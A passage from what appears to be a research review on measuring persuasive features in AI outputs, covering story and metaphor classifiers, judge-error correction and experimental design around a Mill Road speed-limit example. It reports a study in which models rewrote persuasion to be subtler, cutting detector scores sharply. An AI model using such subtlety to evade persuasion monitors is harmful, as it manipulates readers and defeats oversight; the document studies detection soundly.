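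For text chats that aim to change opinions, the first interpretation has better support. It has held up in tests with tens of thousands of people, and the exceptions that Chen and colleagues found showed an advantage for calls to action, not stories. It doesn't extend to pictures, because none of these evaluations had a model produce one. For behaviour, the only evidence so far is a single comparison in which vivid imagery was one of several ingredients.

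Another reason for caution is how much attention the participants gave the messages. Researchers paid them to read a chatbot's messages and reply, often for ten minutes or more. According to the elaboration likelihood model, arguments should matter most and cues least in that situation. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would keep up such demanding political conversations outside a survey. A resident who glances at the red glove for two seconds while scrolling through her phone is thinking much less about Mill Road, and that may be when a picture is most likely to persuade her.

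## Detecting stories, metaphors and imagery in model outputs

A campaign group that asks two chatbots for a thousand Mill Road leaflets each may get mostly stories from one and mostly statistics from the other. A measure of propensity would capture that difference. DeepMind left out stories, metaphors and imagery when it counted manipulative cues, but linguists and computer scientists have developed ways to detect all three, mostly by studying human writing. Their classifiers recognize stories fairly well and metaphors less reliably. Models that can process images are poor at assessing whether a picture is persuasive.

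### Units, rules and agreement

How much metaphor researchers find depends on the unit they label. Suppose a leaflet reads, "Mill Road is the town's front room, and we let strangers race through it." Researchers who label whole leaflets would count all of it as metaphorical, while those who label individual words would count only "front room", which is two of the fourteen words.

Researchers then write coding rules and have several people apply them independently. The percentage of labels on which those people agree can be misleading, because two people who each call half the leaflets stories at random will still agree on about half. Statistics such as kappa correct for this:

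kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two people agree on 70 per cent of the leaflets when chance would produce 50 per cent, kappa is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Researchers can then use the human labels to train or test a classifier, a program that labels new texts automatically. Its sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of stories that it flags. Its specificity is the share of non-stories that it does not flag. Its precision is the share of flagged texts that are stories. Many papers report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1.

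### Finding stories

In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to find stories on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They used an earlier classifier to pick 100 discussions that seemed rich in stories, and seven students labelled whether each of the 620 posts and comments contained one. At least half the students saw a story in 43 per cent of the posts and comments. The rate across the forum will be lower, because the researchers chose discussions likely to contain stories.

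The students' kappa was only .40, but their disagreement was systematic. They fell into two groups with higher agreement within each (.50 and .61), and the same students were strict or lenient in both halves of the texts. People apparently differ in how much has to happen before they call something a story, so any figure for how often a model tells stories depends partly on who sets the threshold.

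The students also rated six narrative features from 1 to 5. Three concern the text itself and three concern its likely effect on a reader. The leaflet about Joan Doyle illustrates most of them:

| Feature | Type | What it means | In the Joan Doyle leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Text | Clear characters drive the action | Joan goes to the bakery |
| Event sequencing | Text | Events follow one another in time | She steps off the kerb, then hears brakes |
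| World making | Text | Details build up a setting | The bend, the kerb and the bakery |
| Suspense | Reader response | Hints about what is coming delay the outcome | A van comes round the bend |
| Curiosity | Reader response | Missing details about the past intrigue the reader | Why does a neighbour now fetch the bread? |
| Surprise | Reader response | Unexpected information changes the reader's understanding | Little or none |

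Ratings of the text features typically differed from the average by less than half a point, and ratings of the reader-response features by about two-thirds of a point. It is harder to agree on how suspenseful a text is than on whether it has characters. The researchers dropped world making from their later analyses because only 8.7 per cent of the texts had much of it.

They then trained several encoders, which are fairly small language models that analyse text and don't generate it. The encoders learned from 496 of the texts, and the researchers tested them on the other 124. They gave the same test to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which received a definition of each feature but no examples. The F1 scores were:

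| Feature | Best encoder | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | .84 | .78 | .83 |
| Agency | .71 | .49 | .49 |
| Event sequencing | .77 | .60 | .73 |
| Suspense | .77 | .57 | .20 |
| Curiosity | .87 | .73 | .47 |
| Surprise | .80 | .71 | .61 |

The encoders scored highest on every feature, but on stories the larger Llama model was so close that a test of 124 texts is too small to show which is better. The encoders had an advantage because they were trained on hundreds of texts from the same forum, labelled by the same students. Llama was given no examples of how those students used the word "suspense". Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a newer model with some examples in its prompt might do much better.

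The wording of the question affected Llama's answers too. The researchers asked it whether each feature was present, and separately asked it to rate the feature's strength. When they converted the ratings into yes or no, the two sets of answers agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of .46 for the smaller model and .56 for the larger one.

### Stories and changed minds

On ChangeMyView, a person who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them. Nabhani and colleagues ran their classifiers on 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015 and looked for features associated with deltas. They accounted for the comment's length, who wrote it and whose opinion it addressed.

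Comments that were more story-like were more likely to win a delta, with 1.57 times the odds for each increase of one standard deviation in the story score. Only about 1 per cent of comments win a delta, so for a typical comment this means a rise to about 1.6 per cent. Among the separate features, curiosity had the strongest link (1.82 times the odds), followed by suspense (1.16). Agency and event sequencing had almost no link. Surprise was associated with slightly lower odds (0.89) when the researchers used its score, but with higher odds (1.51) when they recorded only whether it was present. Such reversals are common when measures overlap, as curiosity, suspense and surprise probably do, so the figures for single features are less reliable than the overall result.

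These are correlations, because nobody randomly chose which comments would tell a story. A nurse, for example, is more likely both to tell a story about hospitals and to know something that changes a reader's mind. Controlling for the author accounts for some people being more persuasive in general, but not for the nurse knowing more about hospitals than about tax. Some opinions may also both invite personal stories and be easier to change.

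The curiosity score may also partly measure how interesting a comment is, because the classifier learned it from readers' judgements of how intriguing a text was. Interesting comments may persuade for many reasons. Two earlier studies of the same forum, one of them by members of the same team, found little connection between stories and deltas. They used a cruder classifier, which may have missed a link that the new scores revealed, but the result is not yet secure because it depends on the choice of classifier.

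Even a perfect classifier would measure only how often a feature occurs. Suppose one chatbot puts a dull anecdote in 400 of its thousand leaflets and another puts a gripping one in 50 of its thousand. The first uses anecdotes more often, but the second may change more minds, or neither may change any. In DeepMind's public policy conversations, a higher number of manipulative cues did not clearly increase persuasion.

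### Counting metaphors word by word

Linguists have a standard method for finding metaphors, the metaphor identification procedure, or MIP, which the Pragglejaz Group (2007) published. An analyst goes through these steps:

1. Read the whole text to understand it.
2. Divide it into lexical units, which are mostly single words.
3. Work out what each unit means in this text.
4. Decide whether the unit has a more basic meaning in other contexts today. Basic meanings tend to be more concrete, more precise, historically older or related to bodily action. They need not be the most common ones.
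5. If the two meanings contrast, but comparing them makes sense of the one in the text, mark the unit as metaphorical.

"Front room" is easily identified as a metaphor by this test, because its basic meaning is part of a house and the leaflet applies it to a street. But the procedure also finds metaphors in the leaflet that seemed to be a plain argument. In "cut the limit", the basic meaning of "cut" involves a blade. In "eleven people there in five years", the basic meaning of "in" is about space.

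MIPVU, an extended version from VU University Amsterdam, also covers similes and keeps borderline cases. Its manual, *MIPVU*, stresses that unclear rules about units cause errors and make studies hard to compare. An analyst who counts "front room" as one unit will get a different total from one who counts it as two.

Ordinary metaphors like "cut" and "in" are very common. In *Metaphor in usage*, Steen, Dorst and colleagues analysed nearly 190,000 words of British English with a version of the procedure and found that about one in every 7.5 lexical units was related to metaphor. At that rate, a 300-word chatbot answer contains about 40 such words, and adding a striking comparison with a front room raises the count only to 41. The rate was 18.5 per cent in academic writing and 7.7 per cent in conversation, so a chatbot could get a high score just for writing formally.

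One remedy is to count only metaphors that seem intended as metaphors. *DMIP A method for identifying potentially deliberate metaphor in language use* (2018) proposes testing, roughly, whether the text draws attention to the source of the comparison itself. The leaflet leads residents to think about a front room, whereas readers can understand "cut the limit" without thinking about a blade. But this test could exclude metaphors that matter. Many people speak of "waves" of immigrants without intending a comparison with the sea, and the phrase may still make immigration sound like something to hold back.

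Language models can do some of this labelling. *Metaphor identification using large language models* (2025) reports that models in an earlier study did better than chance but marked too many words as metaphorical and had trouble with function words such as "in". Fine-tuning (training a model further on labelled examples) worked better than detailed instructions. Chatbots are also poorly suited to labelling word by word. According to *A Reproducible Multi-Architecture Baseline for Token-Level Chinese Metaphor Identification* (2026), a chatbot has to give a yes or no for every word, whereas an encoder gives each word a probability that researchers can adjust.

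Accuracy is a poor measure of how well any of these systems work. In texts like those of Steen, Dorst and colleagues, a program that labelled every word literal would be right about 87 per cent of the time but find no metaphors.

### Dehumanizing metaphors for immigrants

Another way to keep the number of results manageable is to look only for particular metaphors. In *When People are Floods*, Mendelsohn and Budak (2025) chose seven that earlier researchers had found in debates about immigration. These describe immigrants as animals, vermin, parasites, water, a commodity, an invading army or a physical pressure on the country.

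The researchers gave every tweet two scores for each comparison. For the first, a language model listed the metaphorical words and matched them to the comparisons, such as "flooding" to water. The researchers divided the number of matches by the logarithm of the tweet's length, so that one metaphor counts for more in a short tweet. For the second, software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers measured how close the tweet was to example sentences such as "they flood in". This score can pick up a tweet that treats people as vermin without using an obvious word like "infest". Adding the two scores worked better than using either alone.

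To test the method, the researchers had about eight people judge each of 1,600 tweets. Agreement was low, at .32 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The two researchers had reached .67 on a trial set of 80 tweets. They attributed some of the disagreement to real differences in what people hear as a metaphor. When they counted a tweet as metaphorical if at least 30 per cent of its judges did, the best system scored a randomly chosen metaphorical tweet above a non-metaphorical one about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When they required 80 per cent of the judges, the figure rose to about 87 per cent. The method works best on metaphors that nearly everyone notices, so it may be less useful for finding those that influence people without their noticing.

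Mendelsohn and Budak then scored 400,000 American tweets. Conservatives used each of the seven comparisons more than liberals did. Tweets that compared immigrants to animals, vermin or parasites got more retweets, particularly when liberals wrote them. The researchers make no causal claim, and a retweet doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

A high score also doesn't show which view a metaphor supports, so researchers who want to know that have to label it separately. Some of the highest-scoring liberal tweets condemned conservatives by quoting their talk of an "infestation". Others protested that the authorities "cage them like animals". Similarly, a chatbot that explains why it is wrong to call people vermin could get a high vermin score.

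### Judging pictures

Pictures have no obvious unit like the word, so researchers usually label the whole image. *PVP*, a collection labelled this way, contains 28,454 images for 596 messages such as "Do not smoke". About half came from the image generator DALL-E and the rest from a Google search.

Each image follows one of nine strategies. Eight of them cover four types of consequence: how other people would see the viewer, how the viewer would feel, how others would feel and what else would happen. Each type has a positive version, which shows the benefits of following the advice, and a negative version, which shows the harm of ignoring it. To discourage smoking, a positive image might show friends enjoying clean air, and a negative one might show a lonely smoker. The ninth strategy shows that many people already behave as advised.

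A total of 2,521 Korean adults rated from 0 to 10 how strongly images motivated them to follow the message, and four people rated each image. They also filled in questionnaires about their personality, values and moral views. Images that showed the viewer's own negative feelings scored highest on average (5.83), and those that showed the viewer making a bad impression scored lowest (3.73).

The message seems to have mattered at least as much as the picture. "Reduce your speed when there are many pedestrians" had the highest average rating, 8.19, and "Do squats" had the lowest, 1.70. People also gave higher ratings to advice they already followed (5.0 versus 4.3). No control group rated the messages without pictures, so a rating of 8 may only mean that someone already agreed with the message.

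These ratings are hard to predict, partly because people disagree about the same image, which limits how well any system could do. The best system, a small Llama model that the researchers had trained on the collection, produced scores that correlated at .25 with individual viewers' ratings. For GPT-4o, the correlation was .19. Information about the viewer's values helped very little, as the same Llama model reached .23 without it. The researchers still used their best system to compare models that invent persuasive images. The highest-scoring model averaged 4.77 and the lowest 4.45, a small difference on such a weak measure.

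Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, set an easier test. They kept only the 562 images that all four viewers had rated as very persuasive (8 to 10) or very unpersuasive (0 to 2), and asked several models to tell them apart. GPT-5 recognized 98.9 per cent of the persuasive images, but only 51 per cent of the images it called persuasive were. The published percentages imply that it called 176 of the 178 persuasive images persuasive, but also 169 of the 384 unpersuasive ones, a specificity of 56 per cent. Its overall accuracy was 69.6 per cent, compared with the 68.3 per cent it would have scored by calling every image unpersuasive.

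The models seemed to treat a relevant object as proof that a picture worked. GPT-5 was more likely to wrongly approve an image when it showed an object mentioned in the message. For example, it might approve a dull photograph of a road for a leaflet about speeding. Telling the models that such features were only supporting evidence usually reduced false positives slightly. Asking them to reason step by step helped some models and made others worse.

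The sensible way to measure propensity is to ask a model what a picture contains and leave the picture's persuasiveness to experiments. People can check the answer to a question like "Does this image show a child's belongings on a road?"

### Persuasion written to be subtle

Most of these classifiers learned from text that people wrote, and AI-written persuasion may look different. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, started with persuasive passages from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and ChangeMyView. Four language models paraphrased each passage, rewrote it to be more subtle, rewrote it to be more forceful, or wrote a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary. The same four models then had to separate persuasive from non-persuasive texts. The average changes in F1, relative to the human-written passages, were:

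| Version | Change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.7% |
| Subtle rewrite | −20.4% |
| Forceful rewrite | +5.3% |
| New text | +9.8% |

Models persuade overtly unless asked to be subtle, and other models detect it, so AI-written persuasion is not harder to detect in general. The subtle versions used more words like "might" and more plain statements, and some detectors missed most of them. On news passages, the F1 score fell from .74 to .40 for GPT-4.1 mini, but only from .76 to .65 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The pattern was the same in five other languages.

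The instruction for the subtle versions called for persuasion that was "harder to detect", so some decline in detection was likely. A lower detection score could also mean weaker persuasion. Trained annotators checked a sample of the AI-written texts and nearly always agreed that the texts were persuasive and followed the instructions, but nobody measured whether they changed readers' minds. Even so, the result matters for comparing models, because a model with a lower rate of detected persuasion may persuade less often or just more subtly.

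### Correcting for an imperfect judge

An LLM judge will miss some stories and flag some texts that aren't stories, so the rate it reports is usually wrong. Researchers can correct the rate if they know how often it makes each mistake. The flagged texts consist of real stories that the judge caught and other texts that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

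Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of .80 and a specificity of .95 flags 120 of 1,000 Mill Road leaflets as stories, an observed rate of 12 per cent. The true rate is then (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3 per cent. This means about 93 leaflets are stories, of which the judge flags 75. It also flags 45 of the other 907. More than a third of its flags are wrong, even though it classifies about 95 per cent of non-stories correctly, because non-stories far outnumber stories.

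Researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. If the figures for the Mill Road judge came from 100 stories and 100 non-stories, their method gives an interval from about 2 to 15 per cent. Running the judge on more leaflets would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. Under their rule for dividing up the human labelling, people would label nearly four non-stories for every story in this case.

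*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) also points out that the formula gives a negative rate when the observed rate is lower than the judge's false alarm rate. If the Mill Road judge flagged only 3 per cent of leaflets, the corrected rate would be −2.7 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to just over 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

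A judge that misses most cases is especially misleading when it reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of AI agents that handle transactions, which recognized only about a fifth of the kinds of fault that people found. On one set of conversations it reported no faults at all. Even if the judge raised no false alarms, correcting that count for its errors would still give zero, however many faults it had missed. People would have to read the conversations to find out how many faults there were.

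### A separate check for each domain and medium

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when stories are more common in the new texts than in the labelled sample. But it requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, and they often don't. Suppose researchers checked the Mill Road judge on leaflets and then used it on chat conversations, where people mention small events all the time. If its specificity there is .90 instead of .95, an observed rate of 12 per cent means a true rate of 2.9 per cent, but the old specificity would give an estimate of 9.3 per cent, more than three times too high.

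Researchers find changes of this kind whenever they look for them. The ARGUS story classifiers did less well on other collections of texts, and the earlier classifier did less well on ChangeMyView. Modzelewski's detectors scored between .74 and .76 on human-written news but only .62 to .67 on ChangeMyView. Half of the texts were persuasive, so a program that labelled every text persuasive would have scored .67. The detectors may have scored lower on ChangeMyView because nearly everyone on that forum is trying to change someone's mind.

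Comparing two chatbots raises the same problem. If one tells obvious stories and the other works brief anecdotes into its arguments, a judge may have a sensitivity of .90 for the first and .50 for the second. Applying a single correction to both would then underestimate how often the second chatbot tells stories. Researchers who can't check the judge's error rates for every group should at least state their assumptions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to compare human and AI reviews of scientific papers, states that its judge's error rates might not apply to pairs of human reviews because the labelled sample had none.

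A judge that works on text may also fail on video. In *CogenPVG*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made persuasive videos with four versions of an AI system and had people and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate them from 1 to 5. People's average ratings for persuasiveness ranged from 3.17 to 3.76, while Gemini's ranged only from 4.67 to 4.80. Both rated the complete system highest, but Gemini gave its lowest rating to the version people ranked second.

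## Separating the effect of form from the effect of argument

A classifier can show that a chatbot tells many stories, and an experiment can show that it changes minds, but the stories may not be what changed them. To find out, researchers need a matched-content design, in which every group gets the same stated claims and only the form of presentation varies. Language models have made the texts for such experiments easier to produce, but two older problems remain: changing the form nearly always adds some content, and a difference between groups doesn't reveal how readers arrived at their opinions.

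### Building the experiment

To test stories about Mill Road, researchers would first list the claims that every leaflet has to make:

- Drivers have injured eleven people on Mill Road in five years.
- A car at 20 miles an hour stops in about half the distance it needs at 30.
- The council should cut the limit to 20.

A language model can then write the leaflets. The literal one states these claims. A metaphorical one might add that the road is the town's front room, and an illustrated one would print the literal text beside the photograph of the glove. A narrative one could read: "Joan Doyle stepped off the kerb on Mill Road, where drivers have injured eleven people in five years. A van came round the bend at 30. At 20, it would have needed about half the distance to stop. The council should cut the limit to 20."

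The story is longer than the bare claims, so the literal leaflet needs neutral filler, such as where Mill Road begins and ends. But equal length doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Marusich and colleagues had GPT-4o write explanations in three degrees of persuasiveness. The texts were similar in length and reading level, but the most persuasive ones also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the researchers could not say that only persuasiveness had changed.

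Next, each person in a separate group reads one leaflet and marks which of a dozen statements it makes or implies. The list includes some statements that no leaflet should convey, such as that most drivers on Mill Road break the limit. Suppose 85 per cent of those who read the literal leaflet notice the point about stopping distances, but only 60 per cent of those who read the story do. The story has made that argument harder to notice and needs rewriting. If its readers also come away thinking that most drivers speed, it has added an argument. Researchers should decide beforehand how small a difference counts as a match, because a check with few readers can easily miss a large difference.

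Researchers randomly assign participants who have not seen the leaflets to read a story, a literal text or no leaflet, and ask for their opinions before and after. The form effect is the average change in opinion for the story minus the average change for the literal text. Researchers should also test many leaflets of each kind, because a single story that persuades more than a single list of facts may just be an unusually good story.

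### Argyle's experiments

Argyle and colleagues came close to this design in May 2024, with 1,862 Americans in a study of immigration and 1,819 in a study of politics in school lessons. Two control groups read or chatted about board games. In the other four groups, GPT-4 tried to move people away from their existing view with one of the following:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's age, religion, party and other details
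- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model drew out the person's own doubts and had instructions not to introduce new arguments.

GPT-4 wrote new text for each participant in these groups, so the results did not depend on the wording of one message.

To check that the arguments matched, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize the main argument of each text in one sentence. They used software to convert the full texts and the summaries into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then plotted these in two dimensions. The full texts formed a separate cluster for each approach, while the summaries overlapped. They concluded that the texts differed in presentation but made the same core argument.

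This check is useful but lenient, because a one-sentence summary leaves out the evidence and examples that might persuade someone. Summaries of the motivational interviews also overlapped with the others, even though the model supplied no new arguments in those interviews. A check that doesn't distinguish an argued case from an interview could also miss that a story omits the stopping distances. The check also relies on a language model's reading of the texts, which may differ from how participants understood them.

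Every approach shifted views by a similar amount, 2.5 to 4 points, except that the motivational interview had no clear effect on views about immigration. Neither tailoring nor conversation detectably improved on the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest approach, though the researchers had expected it to work best. People's willingness to vote for a candidate who shared the message's position shifted by similar amounts.

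Argyle and colleagues caution that they tested only tailoring by personal background and short chats, so other kinds of tailoring or longer conversations might persuade more. Their groups did not differ in their use of stories, metaphors or pictures. But a message and a conversation are very different ways of presenting a case, and if their effects differ by less than two points, researchers comparing a metaphor with a literal sentence should probably plan for an even smaller difference.

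### Strong and weak arguments in both forms

A form effect doesn't show whether readers evaluated the arguments less. Researchers can test this by adding the comparison between strong and weak arguments that Petty and Cacioppo used for the elaboration likelihood model. In the following invented example, each figure is the number of points by which a leaflet moves opinion on a 100-point scale:

| Form | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
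|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Narrative | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The story has no advantage when the arguments are strong and a 3-point advantage when they are weak, so the gap between strong and weak arguments falls from 4 points to 1. According to the elaboration likelihood model, this 3-point change, called an interaction, suggests that people who read the story evaluated the arguments less. Researchers who tested only strong arguments would have found no effect of form.

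Interactions take many participants to detect, because the estimate combines four averages and each has its own error. If opinions have a standard deviation of σ and each group has n people, then:

standard error of the interaction = 2σ / √n

For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the true interaction, δ, has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. Solving for n gives:

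n = 31.4σ² / δ²

With a standard deviation of 20 and an interaction of 3, n is about 1,400 per group, or 5,600 people across all four groups. Detecting the 4-point gap between the two literal leaflets would take only about 390 per group. If people are also asked for their opinions beforehand, and these correlate at .8 with their final opinions, adjusting for them reduces the 1,400 to about 500.

Researchers often underestimate these numbers. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, such as the average difference between stories and literal texts. If the interaction is also half the size, it takes sixteen times as many people to detect. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn explains that if a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, a follow-up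 that tests whether something eliminates the effect has only a 51 per cent chance of success with the same number of people per group. If the effect shrinks by 70 per cent instead of disappearing, the follow-up needs four times as many people per group as the first study.

*Strategic Storytelling*, by Krause and Rucker, reports three experiments comparing facts presented alone with the same facts in a story. According to *Facts and stories* (2019), a press release about the research, 397 Americans in the first experiment read about an invented phone, the Moonstone. With strong facts, the phone could survive a fall of up to 30 feet; with weak facts, up to 3 feet. Half the participants read only the facts, and half read a story that contained them. The story made weak facts more persuasive and strong facts less persuasive, and a second experiment with 389 people had similar results. In the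 third, 293 people read about an invented flu medicine. When the facts were strong, 34 per cent of those who read them alone gave their email address to learn more, compared with 18 per cent of those who read them in a story.

Stories made strong facts less persuasive, and this is the most informative result. If stories only made people feel more positive, they should have helped strong facts too. Krause concludes that stories make people less able to evaluate facts. But some readers may not have noticed the 30 feet among the other details, which a comprehension check could reveal. A story can also turn a weak fact into a better reason. Someone who reads about a phone sliding off a kitchen table may realize that a 3-foot fall is the kind that matters to her.

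The experiments were also small for this purpose. With about 100 people per group, the first could reliably detect an interaction only if it was larger than about 0.56 standard deviations, nearly four times as large as the one in the invented example. The effect may really be that large for products nobody has an opinion about yet, or chance may have exaggerated it. If the flu experiment's groups were equal in size, the interval for its 16-point difference runs from about 2 to 30 points.

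Schreiner, Appel and colleagues found in *Argument Strength and the Persuasiveness of Stories* that stories with strong arguments persuaded people more than stories with weak ones. According to *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, a study of conspiracy fiction, this was especially true of initially sceptical readers. The finding is compatible with a narrower gap, since the strong story in the invented example is also more persuasive than the weak one. But it counts against the idea that absorbed readers stop evaluating arguments altogether.

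Krause-Galoni and Rucker, in *Fact versus Fiction*, found that people thought more about a story's arguments when these were grouped together than when they were scattered through the story, and were no less absorbed. An experiment that tests only one arrangement could therefore give a misleading answer about stories in general.

### Measuring how a message worked

Counting readers' objections is a poor test of how carefully they examined a story that states no position to object to. A matched-content design makes the counts easier to compare, because every leaflet states the same claims. Even then, a reader may list few objections because she found the case convincing, not because she failed to examine it.

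A planted mistake would be a more direct test. Every leaflet could state that drivers have injured eleven people in five years, "or about five a year", when the correct figure is about two. If fewer readers of the story version spot the mistake, they have checked that claim less carefully. This wouldn't show that they had also failed to consider whether a lower limit would help.

To find out whether people notice a message's influence, researchers should ask what they would think if they had never read it. Asking how persuasive the message was, as Argyle and colleagues did, isn't enough. Suppose that residents who read nothing rate the lower limit 50 out of 100 on average, and those who read the story rate it 56. If the story's readers guess that they would otherwise have said 55, they have noticed only about one of the six points. Researchers should also ask readers of the literal leaflet.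 If they too notice only about a sixth of its effect, people underestimate the influence of arguments just as much, and the story's influence is not unusually covert.

Implicit measures are meant to detect attitudes without asking about them. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and pictures as quickly as they can. A resident who sorts faster when "Mill Road" and "danger" share a response key presumably associates the two. These scores are unstable. In a 2020 review, Anthony Greenwald and Calvin Lai put the average correlation between scores from two sessions at about .50. If half the variation in scores is noise, a true difference of 0.20 standard deviations will look like 0.14, and researchers will need twice as many people to detect it.

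A change in an implicit score also doesn't show that the influence was unconscious. Adam Hahn and colleagues found in 2014 that people could predict their own scores fairly well. The change doesn't show that people will act differently, either. A 2019 meta-analysis by Patrick Forscher and colleagues found no evidence that changing people's implicit scores changed their behaviour.

Attitudes that people form with little thought should fade faster, so researchers can measure opinions again weeks later. Small differences between two forms of a message will be hard to detect by then, since even the AI models that outdid expert persuaders lost most of their effect within months.

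Researchers can also measure opinions during a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. They then grouped the opinion changes of 84 people into patterns. About half of these people barely changed their opinion, while the rest changed it early and then partly reverted. A single question at the end would not have shown this reversal. A drawback of asking repeatedly is that people may try to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

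Behaviour is worth measuring for its own sake, but it doesn't show how a text influenced someone. A resident may sign a petition because a story suspended her judgement, or because it gave her a good reason to act on an opinion she already held.

The most direct way to test whether people endorse an influence is to show them a literal restatement. After giving their opinions, all participants read the same plain summary, such as "The leaflets described one near-miss or listed injuries. One near-miss can't show how common such events are. Here are the injury figures for this road and for similar ones." They then answer again. If the story's advantage disappears, it depended on readers not having that information in mind. If it survives, people may stand by their opinion on reflection, or the feeling may persist even though they no longer think it justified. Asking them whether the story should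 count as a reason would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Why mediation analysis cannot prove the route

Many studies use mediation analysis to try to establish how stories persuade. Researchers estimate how much a story reduces counterarguing and how strongly counterarguing is related to opinion, then multiply the two. If the story removes one objection per reader, and each objection is associated with 2 points less support, the estimated effect through counterarguing is a 2-point increase in support.

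Random assignment lets us trust the estimate of how much the story reduces counterarguing, but not the estimate of how counterarguing affects opinion, because the objections were not randomly assigned. Residents who dislike the lower limit will think of more objections to it, so the objections may be a result of their opinion. The link between empathy and policy support in the trial of AI-written climate letters shows how misleading such a correlation can be.

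The political scientists John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha explain in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) that some difficulties remain even when experiments manipulate the mediator itself. For instance, researchers could distract people to change how much they counterargue, but distraction also affects how well people understand the leaflet.

Multiplying average effects can also mislead when people respond differently. Suppose the story removes two objections from each resident in one half of the group, but objections don't affect those residents' support. In the other half, each objection lowers support by 2 points, but the story doesn't remove any. So the story changes nobody's opinion by removing objections. On average, however, it removes one objection per resident, and each objection lowers support by 1 point. Multiplying these averages gives an effect of 1 point instead of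 zero.

A more modest approach is to give everyone the same list of objections, whichever leaflet they read. If the story then loses its advantage, that advantage depends in some way on objections. But researchers still couldn't tell whether the story had worked by keeping readers from thinking of objections or whether objections weaken stories more than they weaken lists of facts.

### The objection that form always changes content

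Sceptics can argue that no two leaflets in different forms make exactly the same claims. The story about Joan Doyle, unlike the literal leaflet, implies that vans come round the bend at 30 while people are crossing. If the story persuades more people, this extra information may be the reason. Removing Joan and the van would make the claims match, but it would also remove the story. *An Experimental Test of the Persuasive Effect of Source Similarity* points out that researchers have no standard criteria for comparing narrative and non-narrative messages. The same difficulty arises with metaphor, as in the dispute over a neutral control for the "beast" and "virus" texts.

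The objection is correct, and it means that no single comparison can isolate form. Several imperfect comparisons can still narrow the answer. Suppose researchers test four leaflets about Mill Road, with these invented results:

| Leaflet | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
| The three claims | 4 points |
| The three claims, plus a plain statement that a van nearly hit a pedestrian | 5 points |
| The three claims, plus everything that readers in a pilot study said the story implied | 6 points |
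| The story | 7 points |

The story's 3-point advantage over the three claims combines the effects of its form and of the content it implies. When the literal leaflet spells out what readers inferred, the advantage falls to 1 point, which might be due to form. The effect of form could be smaller than that if the pilot readers missed some implications, because part of the remaining point would then come from content. It could be larger if the leaflet told people things that few readers of the story would have worked out.

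Researchers can also compare a gripping story with a dull one about the same events. This keeps more of the content constant, but tests only the effect of how well the story is told. Comparing two metaphors with similar implications, such as a front room and a back garden, can show whether a result depends on one striking phrase. If the story keeps its advantage in all of these comparisons and across many topics, extra content is less likely to be the explanation. If the advantage disappears whenever the literal leaflet includes the claims the story implies, the story probably persuaded people by informing them.

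The argument-quality test has the same weakness, since a story might improve weak arguments more than strong ones. Researchers can ask people to rate the arguments' strength again after reading them in each form, and to explain their ratings.

### Simulated participants

One alternative to an expensive experiment with 5,600 people is to have language models play the participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists a test in which GPT-4 simulated 70 survey experiments, and the effects it predicted correlated with the real ones at about .85 to .94. Such a high correlation shows that a model can tell large effects from small ones across many experiments, but not that it can measure a difference of one or two points between versions of the same leaflet.

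*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several effects from a survey experiment, but the size of the effects, and how they depended on other factors, varied from model to model. This is a serious limitation for the argument-quality test, which measures how the effect of argument strength depends on form.

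Models are also poor at predicting which messages persuade people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) gave eight models 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, where one reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Playing the part of the poster, the models judged 41 to 46 per cent of the replies wrongly; guessing would get 50 per cent wrong. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of .18.

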